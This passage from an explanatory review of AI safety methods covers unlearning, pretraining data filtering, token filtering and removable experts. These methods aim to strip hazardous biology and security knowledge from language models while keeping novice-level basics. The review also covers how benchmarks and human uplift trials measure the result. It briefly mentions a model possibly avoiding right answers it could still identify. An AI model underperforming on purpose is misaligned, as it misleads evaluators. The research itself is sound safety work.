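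The results are weaker evidence about knowledge that a model picked up in its original training. Kale and Harris had trained the harmful material into the models shortly before removing it, and the original models were hardly harmful. A model learns ordinary virology from a huge number of texts, mixed in with the rest of biology, so its knowledge of virology may well be harder to remove cleanly. Even the separation scores they found may be inflated, because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful responses and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, and a model could partly tell them apart by style.

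ConceptGuard also leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, which are the main reason for wanting a novice-level model in biology.

### Keeping weight changes away from harmless questions

If two bodies of knowledge share structure, one remedy is to find the part that harmless questions use and prevent training from changing how the model responds to it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) does this with the harmless questions from ConceptGuard.

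The method runs those questions through the model and records the activations h that enter a chosen layer. It then looks for the directions in which these activations are longest on average, and keeps adding directions until they account for a chosen share, τ, of the total squared length. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V, the projector is:

P = I − V Vᵀ

Here I is the matrix that leaves every list of numbers unchanged, and V Vᵀ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the protected directions. Multiplying an activation by P therefore removes that part and keeps the rest. If W is the layer's original weight matrix and ΔW is the change that unlearning would make, the new weights are:

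W′ = W + ΔW · P

If an activation h lies entirely along the protected directions, P · h is zero, so W′ · h = W · h. The layer's output is unchanged, however large ΔW is.

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers, and that harmless questions produce activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A harmless question at (3, 4) lies along this direction, so P turns it into (0, 0) and unlearning can't affect it. A hazardous question at (4, 3) points in a similar direction. P turns it into (1.12, −0.84), which has a length of 1.4, compared with 5 for the original. Unlearning can act only on this remainder, which gets smaller as the two questions become more alike.

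Real activations don't lie entirely along the protected directions. With τ at 0.95, the unprotected part holds at most 5% of the squared length on average, so it can still be up to about 22% of the length. This 5% limit is guaranteed for the questions Ronchetti used to find the directions, but a new question may fit those directions less well.

Ronchetti tested two versions on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, changing only the last quarter of the layers. One version trains a low-rank adapter to predict hazardous passages badly. The other, called surgery, involves no training: it finds the main directions of the hazardous passages and subtracts the weights' response to them, except where P protects it. With 100 harmless questions, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions in those layers, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning. But the results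 with τ at 0.95 were disappointing.

| Model | WMDP computer security: original / training / surgery | MMLU: original / training / surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 / 40.6 / 39.1 | 57.1 / 56.3 / 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 / 48.0 / 48.2 | 73.9 / 72.9 / 73.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 / 42.1 / 41.6 | 58.0 / 58.2 / 57.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 / 28.1 / 31.5 | 52.4 / 32.3 / 41.1 |

Surgery on Gemma lowered the hazardous score by only 2 points, from 41.1% to 39.1%, and lowered MMLU by slightly more. Granite was the only model that lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general knowledge collapsed too. Changing τ didn't solve the problem. When Ronchetti lowered it to 0.90 for surgery on Gemma, the hazardous score fell by 6 points and MMLU by 7.5. At 0.99, the hazardous score fell by 1 point and MMLU by 0.6.

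All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless questions at this setting, and the original models answered nearly all of them too. But the percentage measures how often a model answers rather than refuses, not whether its answers are right, so a model could lose its basic knowledge of security and still get a perfect score.

The version with training reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%. Ronchetti attributes this to more refusals rather than lost knowledge, which fits the nearly unchanged WMDP scores. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused before training, didn't start refusing afterwards.

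The projector may not be the cause of the weak forgetting. Ronchetti also trained Qwen3.5-4B without it, and the WMDP score still fell by only about 2 points. The training changed only the last quarter of the layers, which may be too few or too late in the network to remove the knowledge. RMU also removed little when Dang and colleagues applied it to the later layers of Zephyr-7B. A fairer test would compare a method known to remove hazardous knowledge with and without the projector.

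To keep novice-level knowledge, a developer should take the protected directions from introductory questions instead of harmless uses, which may be quite advanced. For example, the developer could run a first-year virology course through the model, protect the directions the model uses for it, and then unlearn the research papers. But the two-number example suggests that if the model mostly uses the same directions for the papers as for the course, P will protect much of the advanced material too.

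## Does keeping advanced material out of training preserve the basics?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the advanced material, often in the same weights as the basics. A developer can avoid this overlap by filtering the advanced material out of the training texts. The developer can also train the model on everything but confine the advanced knowledge to weights that can be deleted afterwards.

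In the main experiments, both approaches did little harm to general knowledge. It is much less clear that a model can learn the basics of a subject without learning the advanced part, mainly because the researchers labelled their texts by subject instead of by depth.

### Keywords first, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of models with 6.9 billion weights each, changing only the training data. Training for each model began with 500 billion tokens of web pages (a token is a short piece of text, often a whole word) and continued with another 50 billion tokens that included a larger share of research papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions.

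Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for technical terms. To choose the terms, they had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list those in the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, then dropped any that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with at least two of these terms go on to the second stage, where a small classifier estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes a document if its estimate is above a threshold.

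O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about pathogens. The classifier keeps the one with advice to cover coughs and removes the one that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen. A classifier that always worked this well would remove specialist knowledge while keeping what a novice knows.

The versions tested were cruder. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword list flags. The "weak" filter uses the classifier only in the second phase of training, so it works like the strong filter in the first phase, where each removed about 35 million documents. EleutherAI's web page for the models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, also gives results for an "extra weak" filter, which uses the classifier throughout training with a much higher threshold.

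| Filter | Removed, first phase | Removed, second phase | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Extra weak | 0.9% | 2.0% | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The scores with options shown come from a revised set of questions whose answers are harder to guess. With options hidden, the test measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately and takes the highest as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% either way.

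The weak filter lowered hazardous knowledge about as much as the strong one and left MMLU almost unchanged. The extra weak filter achieved more than half of the weak filter's reduction while removing only a ninth as many documents from the first phase. Much of the hazardous knowledge therefore seems to come from a small share of the documents, which is encouraging for keeping introductory texts in the training data.

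These models had little knowledge to begin with, since O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining texts.

### What happened to introductory biology?

O'Brien and colleagues tested high school and college biology separately. They count these subjects as general knowledge and describe the effect on general knowledge as minor, but they show the biology score only as a bar on a chart. The overall MMLU score gives a rough idea of how large the loss could be. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are closely related to biology. If every subject counts equally and scores on the other 53 didn't change, the weak filter lowered scores on those four by about 1.4 points on average, and the strong filter lowered them by about 24.

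The biology score also leaves out virology, because its topics overlap with WMDP's. That makes sense for measuring side effects, but virology is where a model with novice-level knowledge and one with none should differ most. It is also the subject CUT damaged most.

A small random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed suggests that it may remove some basic material. The sample includes an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics and a popular article about the deadliest viruses, both containing things a novice might know. It also includes a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an article about a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

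The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. The weak filter's threshold was about 1%, so it removed even documents that the classifier considered 98% likely to be harmless. The classifier also read long documents in pieces, and the filter removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold. One advanced chapter could therefore exclude an entire introductory textbook from training. But the researchers replaced what the weak filter removed in the second phase with documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had approved. This kept up the supply of scientific text and may have helped preserve the basics.

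The same kind of classifier could probably learn to separate textbook from specialist material, but it would need different examples. Most of the original classifier's expert-labelled examples came from WMDP's collections of 24,453 papers to forget and 66,360 papers on general biology. Both collections consist of research papers, so they differ in topic but hardly in level. The researchers also had a model rewrite the papers to forget as graduate-level lectures, articles and exams, and these versions kept the "unwanted" label. To filter by depth, a developer could add introductory texts on the same topics to the harmless examples.

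### A filtered model with the right document

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use a document in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

A real novice would do the same, so in this respect a filtered model imitates one fairly well. Models that the researchers had altered with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that scrambles activations on hazardous text, did badly even when given the answer. That is an advantage for safety, but a student who gave such a model a virology article and asked for an explanation would get little help.

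The test doesn't show that the filtered models kept their basic biology, because a question that is trivial to answer with the abstract mostly tests reading. It does suggest a way to serve specialists. O'Brien and colleagues say a company could connect the filtered model to a database of specialist documents for trusted users only. They also say that a model with a search tool may give people little extra help, since they can search for themselves. That seems too optimistic, because a novice who finds a research paper may still need help to understand it.

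### Filtering one word at a time

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only part of each document is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the training documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter also lets many medical tokens through.

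The experiments tested two ways to filter tokens. With masking, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and replaces each medical word with a placeholder so the model never sees it. In the sentence "The plumber caught pneumonia in March", masking lets the model use "pneumonia" to predict the words that follow, while removal leaves it only the placeholder.

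Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the loss of medical ability as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. The exact figure is uncertain, because the researchers describe their models as spanning a factor of about 100 in computing, and a factor of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating to models smaller than any they trained. However, the slowdown grew steadily with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

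Token filtering lowered the largest model's scores on two sets of medical exam questions to around chance. The model's biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not change noticeably. In smaller models, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering that removed the same amount of medicine.

The result looks much worse on health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the models' answers to such questions. Token filtering made the answers about 10 times less correct according to the paper's main text, and up to 20 times according to a chart caption. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal defined a cold as "a lack of heat, usually below 10°C". When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social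 media.

The filter worked as the researchers intended. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, whether the text is a health leaflet or a clinical trial, so the filter was meant to remove a patient's basic knowledge too. The experiment shows that a filter can remove medicine and keep most of biology, but the researchers didn't try to separate basic medicine from advanced medicine.

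### Can labels on words separate basic from advanced?

A token filter could probably come closer to that goal, because of how Rathi and Radford produced their labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe in words. They chose 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. To catch whole phrases, they also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a smaller classifier, which needs less compute, to imitate these labels.

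The features range from "references to health and medical information" to research data on one particular drug. A developer who wanted to filter by depth could use only the specialised features.

Another option is to label whole texts by level. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for sentences or whole documents filtered only slightly worse than one trained on labels for tokens. The reading levels in Zhu and colleagues' generated textbooks could serve as such labels. But advanced knowledge can be written in simple words. A detailed dosing schedule, for example, may consist almost entirely of numbers, days of the week and the word "tablet".

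Rathi and Radford tested how much mislabelled text matters by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective at removing medicine. Filtering more aggressively partly made up for a poor classifier. This removed nearly all the medicine along with much of the harmless text. A large enough model could still learn the harmless subjects from what was left, although it did somewhat worse on them.

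Basic knowledge should survive filtering because it is repeated so often. Thousands of documents explain that viruses need a host, while a specialised laboratory result may appear in only a few. A model can therefore still learn the basics if a filter wrongly removes a tenth of the texts that teach them, though it may learn something it shouldn't if the filter misses a tenth of the specialist texts. Unlearning puts the basics at greater risk, because a basic fact in the forget set can be lost however often the model read it elsewhere.

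However, the advantage depends on the classifier's errors being random. A classifier that treats every explanation of viruses as advanced virology will remove every copy of a basic fact about them.

### Weights that a developer can delete

Filtering leaves specialists with a model that doesn't know their subject. Several other methods train the advanced material into a part of the model that the developer can remove from the public version and keep for approved users.

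These methods control which weights a text can change. After each batch of text, training calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, and uses it to adjust the weights. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, blocks parts of the gradient so that chosen texts change only chosen weights. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and others published in 2025, applies this during pretraining, the first round of training. Texts on the target subject change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer then deletes. Wybitul and colleagues used this technique in their experiment on entanglement.

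Suppose a model's score for the right word is the sum of an ordinary weight and a reserved one. Introductory texts have raised the ordinary weight to 2, and a specialist text requires a score of 5. Training on the specialist text raises the reserved weight to 3 and leaves the ordinary one unchanged, so deleting the reserved weight returns the score to 2. The basics survive because the model learned them from texts that could change the ordinary weight. If a developer had labelled the introductory texts as specialist, the model would have stored the basics in the reserved weight, and deleting that weight would have removed them too.

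Rathi and Radford note that such methods should in principle cope well with imperfect labels. In the example, if the model trains on a specialist text that the developer failed to label, the reserved weight already supplies most of the score, so little error remains and the ordinary weight hardly changes. But the same could happen with an unlabelled introductory text. If the reserved weight already gives the right answer, the ordinary weight will learn little from that text.

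### Removable experts

Selective gradient masking requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that have already learned the hazardous material. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. These experts don't necessarily have anything to do with expertise in a subject.

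REX first measures how much more often the router chooses each expert for hazardous texts than for general ones:

difference = share of hazardous tokens that use the expert − share of general tokens that use it

For example, if one expert handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, the difference is 2 points. If another handles 9% and 1%, the difference is 8 points, so REX would copy the second expert first, even though it handles fewer tokens of both kinds. The copies become the removable experts, and REX scales down the originals to weaken them.

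In the next round of training, hazardous texts change only the removable experts and general texts change only the original ones. REX also prevents the router from choosing the removable experts for general texts, so only the original experts process them. Two extra penalties train the router to send hazardous and general tokens to different experts. Finally, the developer deletes the removable experts and applies a light version of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

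On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the removable experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points, while MMLU changed by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the reduced model's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

Even with a small change in MMLU, the model could have lost much of its introductory virology. Jin and colleagues rely on hazardous knowledge fading from the original experts because the general texts don't reinforce it. Basic virology would presumably fade too if the general texts didn't cover it, and the final round of RMU might damage it further.

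REX lets developers protect the basics simply by putting introductory virology among the general texts. The original experts would then train on it directly, without help from the removable ones. Sorting mistakes would do more harm here than in filtering. A specialist paper misplaced among the general texts would train the experts that stay in the model, and a textbook misplaced among the hazardous texts would train the experts that the developer is about to delete.

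### Experiments with levels

One experiment by O'Brien and colleagues did distinguish between levels, although it falsified the advanced material instead of removing it. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, making anything at college level or above false but plausible and leaving common knowledge unchanged. They then added the rewritten papers to the second phase of a filtered model's training.

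This was meant to give the model false beliefs in place of the knowledge the filter kept out, but it worked no better than filtering alone. Training on the rewritten papers often raised the model's scores on hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the model guess, and that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a consistent false picture. Another drawback for a novice-level model is that a student would be better off with one that doesn't know an advanced fact than with one that has learned a convincing falsehood.

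Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared several levels of filtering in models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Removing all viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins.

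However, the loss was uneven. In the largest model, the retrovirus family accounted for about 78% of the total loss among the well-sampled virus families. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, so their performance on it had the furthest to fall. The levels in this experiment also differ in breadth, since each filter covers a wider or narrower group of viruses. A filter for novice-level knowledge would have to keep the group the same and vary the depth.

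## How can a test tell a novice from an expert and from a blank?

Researchers have judged most of these methods by whether the model scores low on WMDP and high on MMLU. These scores can't distinguish a novice from a blank (a model that knows nothing about the hazardous subject) because they barely depend on knowing the basics of that subject.

### Why a blank beats a novice

Suppose a group of beginners takes two tests on viruses, one basic and one advanced, with four options per question. They average 70% on the basic test and 30% on the advanced one. Three altered models then take the same tests.

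| | Basic | Advanced | Average | Total distance from the beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Model A | 28 | 26 | 27 | 46 |
| Model B | 70 | 31 | 50.5 | 1 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Model A ranks first by the usual measure because it has the lowest advanced score. Its failure on basic questions, such as what a virus is, would barely lower its MMLU score, so a paper that compared A with B would probably present A as the better result.

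Averaging the two test scores doesn't help either, because B and C have almost the same average. C is worse than B, though, because it has less of the knowledge a student needs and more of the knowledge an attacker wants. Only B matches the beginners on both tests.

A test for novice-level knowledge has to set a target for each score separately, because subtracting the advanced score from the basic one doesn't show how high either score is. The difference is 40 points for the beginners, 39 for B, 2 for A and 0 for C, which correctly picks out B. But a model with a basic score of 95% and an advanced score of 55% would also have a difference of 40, and it would know far too much. ConceptGuard's separation score is also a difference between two averages and has the same weakness.

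### Guesswork and sampling error

Some of the right answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses. If a model knows a certain share of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its score is that share plus a quarter of the remainder. Solving for the share gives the usual correction for guessing:

share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

The beginners therefore know about 60% of the basic answers and 7% of the advanced ones. The corrected scores are 4% and 1% for A, 60% and 8% for B, and 33% on both for C. The correction makes C look even less like a beginner, because its advanced score is now about five times the beginners' score.

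The formula assumes that every guess is blind. A beginner who knows none of the answers but can always rule out one wrong option scores 33%, and the formula estimates that they know 11%. Someone with a firm misconception may keep choosing the same kind of wrong answer and score below 25%, which gives a negative estimate. It's safer to compare a model's raw score with those of real people on the same questions, and to use the correction only to interpret the scores.

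The number of questions matters too. The standard error of a score p on n questions is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 70% or 30% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Correcting for guessing widens it to 12. A hundred basic questions are enough to separate A from B, and a hundred advanced ones can separate C from the beginners. But separating A's advanced score of 26% from B's 31% would take roughly 600 advanced questions.

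It also takes more questions to confirm a match than to detect a large difference. To show that a score is within 5 points of 70%, a test needs about 320 questions, and the beginners' average adds further uncertainty. The later version of WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, which is plenty for testing advanced knowledge, but some of MMLU's subject tests have only 100, which is too few for testing basic knowledge this precisely.

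### Diagnosing each concept separately

Even two accurate scores can miss uneven knowledge. A model could get 30% of the advanced questions right by knowing one dangerous topic thoroughly and nothing about the others, while a typical beginner knows a little about each.

Lang and colleagues look for this problem with cognitive diagnosis, a technique from education research that uses a student's right and wrong answers to estimate which concepts the student has mastered. Their benchmark, UNCD-Cyber, treats each language model as a student of computer security.

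Cognitive diagnosis starts with a table, called a Q-matrix, that links questions to concepts. For a short maths test, it might look like this, with a 1 wherever a question requires a concept:

| Question | Fractions | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| What is half of ¾? | 1 | 0 |
| What is 20% of 50? | 0 | 1 |
| What is 10% of ¾? | 1 | 1 |

A student who gets only the first question right probably understands fractions but not percentages. To estimate this for thousands of questions, Lang and colleagues use a formula for the chance of a correct answer:

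chance of a correct answer = σ(f((θ − β) ⊙ q))

Here θ lists the student's mastery of each concept, β lists how difficult the question is on each concept, and q is the question's row in the table. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, which sets the entries for concepts the question doesn't test to zero. The function f combines the remaining entries into one number that rises with mastery, and σ converts that number into a probability.

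Suppose a student's mastery is 0.9 for fractions and 0.2 for percentages, and each question has a difficulty of 0.5. The first question gives (0.4, 0), the second (0, −0.3) and the third (0.4, −0.3). If f adds the entries and multiplies by 5, the student's chances of answering correctly are 88%, 18% and 62%.

Nobody knows the mastery or difficulty values in advance, so training adjusts them until the predicted chances fit the recorded answers. The overall mastery score is the average of θ across the concepts the model was supposed to forget.

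This requires many students, so Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and saved each model at four points during unlearning. They counted the original, intermediate and final models as separate students, and created artificial ones by sampling from each model's answers.

The overall mastery score added little to plain accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.93 with one version of the formula and 0.96 with another, where 1 is a perfect match. The breakdown by concept was more useful. One method cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions about attacks from 62.0% to 16.8%, but the breakdown indicated that the model had kept some proficiency in "collection", one of the benchmark's categories of attack techniques. Two other methods left the model with similar accuracy (56.3% and 57.4%), but one had mainly removed a single category while the other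 had weakened several.

For questions that test a single concept, a developer could get much the same breakdown by counting the right answers in each category. The formula is more useful for questions that mix concepts, because a wrong answer to one doesn't show which concept the model lacks.

### What would a diagnosed novice look like?

The formula could be adapted to look for novices because it takes question difficulty into account. Suppose the easy questions on a concept have a difficulty of 0.2 and the hard ones 0.8. A student with a mastery of 0.4 falls between the two, so the formula predicts mostly right answers to the easy questions and mostly wrong answers to the hard ones.

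No level of mastery fits model C, which did equally well on the easy and hard questions. The formula would probably give it a middling mastery score, much like a beginner's, and the mistake would show up only in the formula's predictions, which would be too low for the hard questions and too high for the easy ones. A developer would therefore have to compare the predictions with the model's actual results at each level of difficulty, as well as check the mastery score.

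The difficulty values also need to come from people. In UNCD-Cyber, they come from the answers of altered models, so a "difficult" question is one that those models often get wrong. A model damaged by unlearning may get questions wrong that any beginner could answer. If beginners took the same test, the formula could place them and the models on one scale.

### Easy questions about attacks

UNCD-Cyber already sorts its questions about attacks by difficulty, using levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. About 26,000 easy questions cover "knowledge" and "comprehension", and each tests a single technique. About 8,000 hard questions cover "application" and "analysis", mostly through realistic scenarios that involve about two techniques each. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven PhD students in computer science checked them.

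These two sets resemble the basic and advanced tests that a novice profile requires, but Lang and colleagues want the model to forget both. They treat accuracy well above 25% as a sign that unlearning has failed. By that standard, the ideal model would keep its general knowledge of computer science but have no knowledge of even basic security topics such as phishing.

The easy questions also aren't all basic. Remembering the name of an obscure tool takes only recall, but only a specialist is likely to have come across it. A developer reusing the questions could give a sample to beginners and move the ones most of them got right to the material the model should keep.

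About 2,000 questions on data structures, computer organisation, networks and operating systems test the knowledge to keep. These subjects aren't the basics of security either, but they are close enough to show damage that MMLU misses. Gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on attacks to 16.8%. It lowered the MMLU score only from 62.2% to 59.8%, but the computer science score fell from 57.2% to 30.2%. Corrected for guessing, the computer science score fell from 43% to 7%.

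None of the eight methods avoided this trade-off on Llama-3-8B. Each either left accuracy on attacks at 50% or more, or pushed accuracy on computer science below 34%. The two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the altered models, so models that lost more knowledge of attacks generally also lost more knowledge of ordinary computing.

The score of 16.8% is also too far below chance to suggest a novice. The model may have been avoiding right answers it could still identify, or it may have kept choosing a letter that was rarely correct.

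### Passing the test without reading the question

Chance level is a misleading baseline if the options give the answers away. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. After the correction for guessing, someone who did this would appear to know 28% of the answers without understanding any of them.

Three language models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% when given the answer options without the questions. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP was published, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

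All three models got the same 405 questions right in this way, nearly a third of the total. With random guessing, we would expect about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a repaired set of 868.

Removing the questions with giveaway options lowers the estimate of what a model knows. The unfiltered model answered 73% of the removed questions correctly but only 43% of the rest. The model trained with the weak filter scored 57% on the removed questions and 34% on the rest. Giveaway options evidently account for much of its 41% score on the full set, which would otherwise suggest a moderate amount of hazardous knowledge.

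However, some of the removed questions may have been good. If only one of four statements about viruses is true, a model that knows some virology can pick it out without seeing the question. Such questions are probably easier than average, so removing them could cut some of the material a beginner would know.

O'Brien and colleagues also repaired the test by hiding the answer options. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, which left 1,076. The filtered models' scores fell close to chance (25%), so most of their above-chance score with visible options may have come from comparing the options.

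A low score could also mean that a model isn't used to multiple-choice tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both models' scores on the repaired set rose by only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them.

The shortcuts also cast doubt on some of the lowest scores from unlearning. After CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on the biology questions, well below what the longest-answer trick achieves. If the original model was using such tricks, CUT must have disrupted them along with its knowledge of biology, whereas a real novice would still use them.

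### Why the model should write its own answers

Even when the options are hidden, the model is still only choosing among four ready-made answers. A student who asks why antibiotics don't cure flu needs the model to write an explanation, and a model can rank the right answer first without being able to write a sensible sentence about it.

Written answers also leave much less room for luck, since a blank can score 25% by choosing letters at random but is very unlikely to stumble on a correct explanation. Wrong written answers also show whether a model produces admissions of ignorance, common misconceptions or gibberish, all of which can accompany the same multiple-choice score.

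The drawback is that the answers have to be graded. In the Python experiments by Song and colleagues, a judge model assessed both the chosen option and the quality of the explanation. But another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had first rewritten the simulated student's replies to improve their grammar and tone. This makes sense for a teaching tool, but it would hide the broken text that a test of unlearning needs to detect. The rewriting may also account for some of the fluency in the published examples.

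A better test would mix the model's unedited answers with answers from real beginners and have experts grade them all without knowing which is which. The graders should mark content separately from style.

The questions should also be new to the training process. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well three models had forgotten a set of texts with how well they had forgotten related texts in different words. The subjects were a fantasy novel, toxic comments and hazardous biology. In 61.1% of cases, the average forgetting scores for the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation. Usually the model had forgotten less of the related text. A model may therefore fail every question based on the papers it was trained to forget and still know much of the surrounding subject.

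Some of that surviving knowledge is welcome in a novice-level model. The related texts that Jia and colleagues generated weren't sorted by level, so their test can't show whether a model has kept the basics or the advanced material. The method might work for this purpose if somebody labelled the generated texts as basic or advanced before testing.

### What do real novices score?

None of these tests compares the models with human beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides some of the missing data. To measure how much language models help people, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use several leading models.

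The people with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high, or 12 percentage points higher. All three figures describe the same uplift, so a safety threshold for uplift should specify which measure it uses.

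Experts also completed four of the eight sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of those three.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |

These scores are low partly because each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Blind guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% of the time with 10, so this format separates knowledge from luck much better than four-option multiple choice does. The experts got most of the questions wrong, so "expert" shouldn't mean a score of 100%.

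The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to an hour and a half. The control scores are also imprecise. The virology test had 60 questions, each given to two participants, so if one of the two was in the control group, 5.1% is about three right answers.

A bigger limitation of using the control scores to define novice level is that they measure what a novice can do with a search engine and plenty of time. They would be a fair target for a model with a search tool, but a model working from its weights alone should be compared with people working from memory. The tests also contain only difficult questions, so they cover just the advanced half of the profile.

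The study suggests that novices often don't know when they are out of their depth. Control participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 35% of the time. An altered model that gives confident wrong answers may therefore be more like a novice than it seems, though such overconfidence isn't worth preserving.

A model's own score was a poor guide to how much it helped people. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On one long virology task, people with models did no better than the control group (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had less to add because everyone had received the key research paper at the start. The instructions for that task also omitted a required section by accident, so the result calls for some caution.

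### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about biology and doing laboratory work take different skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory skills of 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

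The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that having a model helped or hurt.

The models may still have helped a little. On cell culture, the easiest of the three central tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the main result.

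The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Lack of hands-on skill was an obvious obstacle, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found another obstacle, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

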